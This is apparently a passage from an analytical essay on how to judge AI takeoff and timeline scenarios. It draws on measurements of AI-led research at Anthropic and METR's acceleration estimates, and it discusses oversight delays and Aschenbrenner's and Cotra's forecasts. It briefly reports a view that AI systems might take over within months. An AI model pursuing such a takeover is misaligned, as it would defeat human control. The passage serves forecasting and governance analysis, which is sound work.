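Sarma and colleagues describe another definition, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which measures the time from human-level AI to superintelligence. Decades or centuries is slow, months or years is moderate, and minutes to days is fast. The AI researcher Paul Christiano's 2018 definition uses economic growth instead. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles within four years before it first doubles within one. Doubling in four years means growing by about 19 percent a year, compared with about 3 percent now.

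Christiano's test is precise, but statisticians can confirm a four-year doubling only after it is complete. In a fast takeoff, the test would give no clear result until the economy had already doubled in a year. Bostrom's test has a worse problem, because the whole takeoff could happen inside one company before it released anything. Sarma and colleagues think this is why some people worry most about a rapid takeoff with slow adoption, since outsiders would see little of it until the company deployed its systems.

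A third possibility is that bottlenecks slow progress. Even if AI automated all of AI research, reaching superintelligence could still take a decade or more, because better algorithms become harder to find or because experiments need more computer chips. Refuting this view would require showing that AI speeds up research, not only that it does a lot of it.

### What the indicators showed in late 2026

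Until recently, outsiders could only guess at the share of AI research that AI does. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that companies publish this share, along with how well people oversee AI agents and how each company divides its computing power.

According to Anthropic's own figures, reported by Yang (2026) for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, Claude "led" about 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of the work while people gave high-level instructions and supervised. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90 percent of all the research and development, and it did none of it with full autonomy.

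Sarma and colleagues' trigger for reassessment is the substantial automation of more than half of AI research. Whether this has happened depends on what "substantial" means. If collaboration with AI counts, Anthropic passed the mark some time ago, with 90 percent. In August, the company was about halfway there if AI has to lead, and had not started if AI has to work alone. Officials who adopt this trigger need to define "substantial" now, before they know which definition will suit them.

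The share of research that AI does is also different from how much AI speeds research up. Suppose AI did 26 percent of the research instantly and the rest took as long as before. Projects would take 74 percent of the time, so research would go 1 / 0.74 = 1.35 times as fast. Doubling the speed this way would require a share of 50 percent, and a tenfold speed-up would require 90 percent. AI's share can also rise without AI replacing any existing work, because a company may give its agents experiments that nobody would otherwise have run. Sarma and colleagues add that companies may need more automation just to keep up their present pace.

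The speed itself is therefore worth measuring. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best attempt so far. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data. They estimated that scores on a combined index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the 19 months before (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8).

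Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks gave values from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may not carry over to messier work.

A deeper problem with "twice as fast" is that, as Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability*, nobody has a scale of AI ability on which every step is the same size, as every degree is on a thermometer. Moving from 40 to 50 percent on a test may take more or less improvement than moving from 80 to 90. An index built from other tests, or from the same tests weighted differently, could show a different acceleration. METR's range of 1.1 to 2.9 covers different analyses of its data, but part of Lewis's doubt remains even if all of them are sound.

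These uncertainties matter because one of Anthropic's safety commitments depends on whether progress has doubled. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the company's policy defines "dramatic acceleration" as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, where AI could plausibly be the cause. Anthropic wrote in the filing for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who did not work on METR's assessment, thinks it already has. An estimate of 1.9, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8, cannot settle whether progress has doubled.

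### Who can be trusted to measure

Companies hold the data but have an interest in the result. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's case that the risks from automated research were low and found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support it. The case relied partly on a staff survey that METR thought was too small and poorly framed to show much. METR's earlier experiment with programmers also showed that people's estimates of how much AI speeds them up are unreliable.

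Outside evaluators did better in the autumn, but the public cannot fully check their work. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that Anthropic had used this right. This is much better than relying on a company's word, but other researchers cannot repeat the analysis.

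The results also came late. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models the company had on 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed its early warning threshold. METR said so publicly on 5 November, 113 days later. That delay would hardly matter in a ten-year takeoff, but it would take up almost a third of a one-year takeoff.

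### What can be judged before a takeoff

The final check on a takeoff scenario may come too late, so judges have to assess the parts they can examine beforehand. Most such scenarios are chains of conditional claims in which AI speeds up research, faster research produces better AI, and better AI speeds up research further. The important question is how much the better AI adds to the speed of research.

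A simple calculation shows why. An "old year" is the amount of progress AI made in a year before the acceleration. Suppose research now runs at twice the old speed, so the next old year takes six months. The table shows what follows under three assumptions about how much each old year adds to the speed.

| Effect of each old year of progress | Speed after six months | Time for five old years of progress |
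|---|---|---|
| Speed doubles | 4 times the old speed | About 12 months |
| Speed rises by a quarter | 2.5 times | About 20 months |
| No further effect | 2 times | 30 months |

The first row follows the kind of curve that titotal criticised in the AI 2027 forecast, with infinitely many steps in a single year. It deserves the same suspicion, since something would eventually prevent that. But the assumptions lead to different predictions within six months, so a judge can test them early. An estimate as precise as METR's could distinguish a speed of 4 from a speed of 2, but could not reliably distinguish 2.5 from 2.

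Forecasters can also be scored on their predictions of how much AI speeds up research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, recalls that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. The post also quotes an extrapolation by Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and comes close to automating it by the end of that year. This claim about takeoff can be checked then, before any takeoff could be over.

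The last test of a scenario is whether institutions could respond in the time it allows. METR spent eleven weeks on its assessment and published it a week later. The American government took 67 days to go from the first news of Covid-19 to the first emergency funding. In sequence, those steps take about five months. If evaluators first waited six months to see whether the speed had doubled to 4, eleven of the twelve months in the fastest case would have passed by the time the government had acted on their answer.

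A scenario in which a government notices, debates and legislates during a one-year takeoff is implausible, and readers can judge that today. A government can leave itself fewer steps to take during a takeoff by drafting the law in advance, keeping evaluators inside the companies permanently instead of for eleven weeks, and deciding beforehand who may order a halt. If a real-time rehearsal still takes five months, the plan fails for any takeoff shorter than that.

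### A test for each aim

| Aim | Test | When to run it | Who should run it | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Score dated claims that carry probabilities; for a takeoff, score forecasts of the speed-up | Every year for a timeline, every few months for a takeoff | Forecasting researchers for public data, and outside evaluators for company data | Events fall outside the stated range too often, or the writer gave no probabilities |
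| Changing how people think | Compare the later forecasts of readers and of similar people who did not read the scenario | Before reading, just after, and a year later | Researchers who did not help to write it | Readers become more confident without becoming more accurate |
| Shared understanding | Ask people who disagree to explain each other's view and name the news that would change their own | Straight after they have discussed the scenario | An organiser with no stake in the answer | People give the same date but would react to the same news in opposite ways |
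| Prompting a decision | Check which plan changed, who is responsible and whether the plan would be ready in time | A rehearsal now, and an audit within a year | Auditors or a committee of the legislature | Nobody changed anything, or the plan takes longer than the scenario allows |

Readers should judge a scenario only by the aims its writers chose, except that accuracy can matter even when it wasn't one of those aims. When writers use a scenario to argue for an expensive decision that would be a mistake if AGI arrived at another time, they need some evidence for their date, whether or not they call the scenario a prediction.

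### A timeline scenario: Situational Awareness

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, an essay arguing that AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible". By AGI he meant AI that could do the work of an AI researcher. The essay also describes a takeoff, but its claims about the years up to 2028 make it a good test case for judging timelines.

| Claim | When it falls due | Position in late 2026 |
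|---|---|---|
| A single technology company could be earning $100 billion a year from AI | Mid-2026 | Late; Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year in September |
| Openly released models fall behind as companies keep their methods secret | No exact date | Wrong so far; the best are some months behind the leading public models |
| AI can do the work of an AI researcher | End of 2027 | Undecided; Claude led about 26 percent of Anthropic's research in August |
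| The American government starts its own AGI project | 2027 or 2028 | Undecided |

On accuracy, Aschenbrenner's essay did well to take rapid progress seriously when most forecasters underestimated it. But readers could take "strikingly plausible" to mean 30 percent or 70, so judges won't be able to tell in January 2028 whether he was well calibrated. Revenue was a fair thing to extrapolate, and the essay's error was small compared with the errors of forecasters who expected far less.

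An exercise aimed at shared understanding should ask what evidence would move Aschenbrenner and his critics towards each other. He expected more computing power and steady improvements in method to be enough to reach AGI. Sarma and colleagues suggest watching models that cost $10 billion or more to train, to see whether they can handle problems unlike anything in their training data. If they can, people who think AI needs fundamentally new ideas should move towards Aschenbrenner's view. If the models keep failing despite the extra money, he should move towards theirs. Workshop organisers using his essay could ask both sides to commit to these changes of view before the results come in.

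The mistake about open models matters most for decisions. Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to protect its lead by locking down the leading laboratories. If rivals can download something nearly as good a few months later, better security extends that lead by months, not years. He could reply that the real gap may be larger because, as Mowshowitz's post points out, companies have unreleased models stronger than their public ones. Protecting models from theft is worth some money whether AGI comes in 2027 or 2035. The case for a national AGI project depends much more on the date, and a government should want better evidence than Aschenbrenner's essay offers before starting one.

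### A takeoff scenario: superintelligence within a year

On 6 November 2026, the day after METR's report, Cotra published a one-sentence takeoff scenario. If acceleration compounds, she wrote, "the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year". She uses "naive" to warn readers that she is showing where a curve leads. Others gave similar warnings as their own views. According to Mowshowitz, Christiano, whose definition of slow takeoff dates from 2018, said in November that AI systems might take over within 6 to 12 months. Christiano also called for a pause.

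Cotra's conditional claim should be tested before November 2027, because its condition can be checked earlier. If each year's worth of progress at the old pace doubles the speed of research, research at Anthropic should be running at about four times its old pace by May 2027. A measured speed of only twice the old pace would count heavily against the extrapolation, but it would not refute the idea of a takeoff over several years.

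Researchers could test how the sentence affects readers' thinking by asking people who had read the post whether Cotra predicted superintelligence by late 2027. Those who answered yes would have missed the "if", the most important word in the sentence. Newspaper readers who saw only a headline would probably make this mistake more often.

Shared understanding is harder to reach on takeoff than on timelines, because one of the main disagreements is over evidence that few people have seen. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. But Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the bottleneck analysis, so people who expect research to run into limits cannot tell whether METR looked for the ones they have in mind. The two sides could still agree on which results to watch for. If Claude comes to lead 90 percent of Anthropic's research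 while research stays near twice its old pace, the people who expect bottlenecks will have been right about something important. If the pace rises along with Claude's share, they should worry more.

The scenario leaves unusually little time for decisions. A government that thought it even 10 percent likely could not hire a testing team or pass a complicated law in time, but it could find out what the companies know, decide who has the authority to stop a training run, and rehearse giving the order. Mowshowitz wants Congress to ask for the unredacted report and supports a subpoena if necessary. A committee that tried this would learn how many weeks it takes to find out what the companies know.
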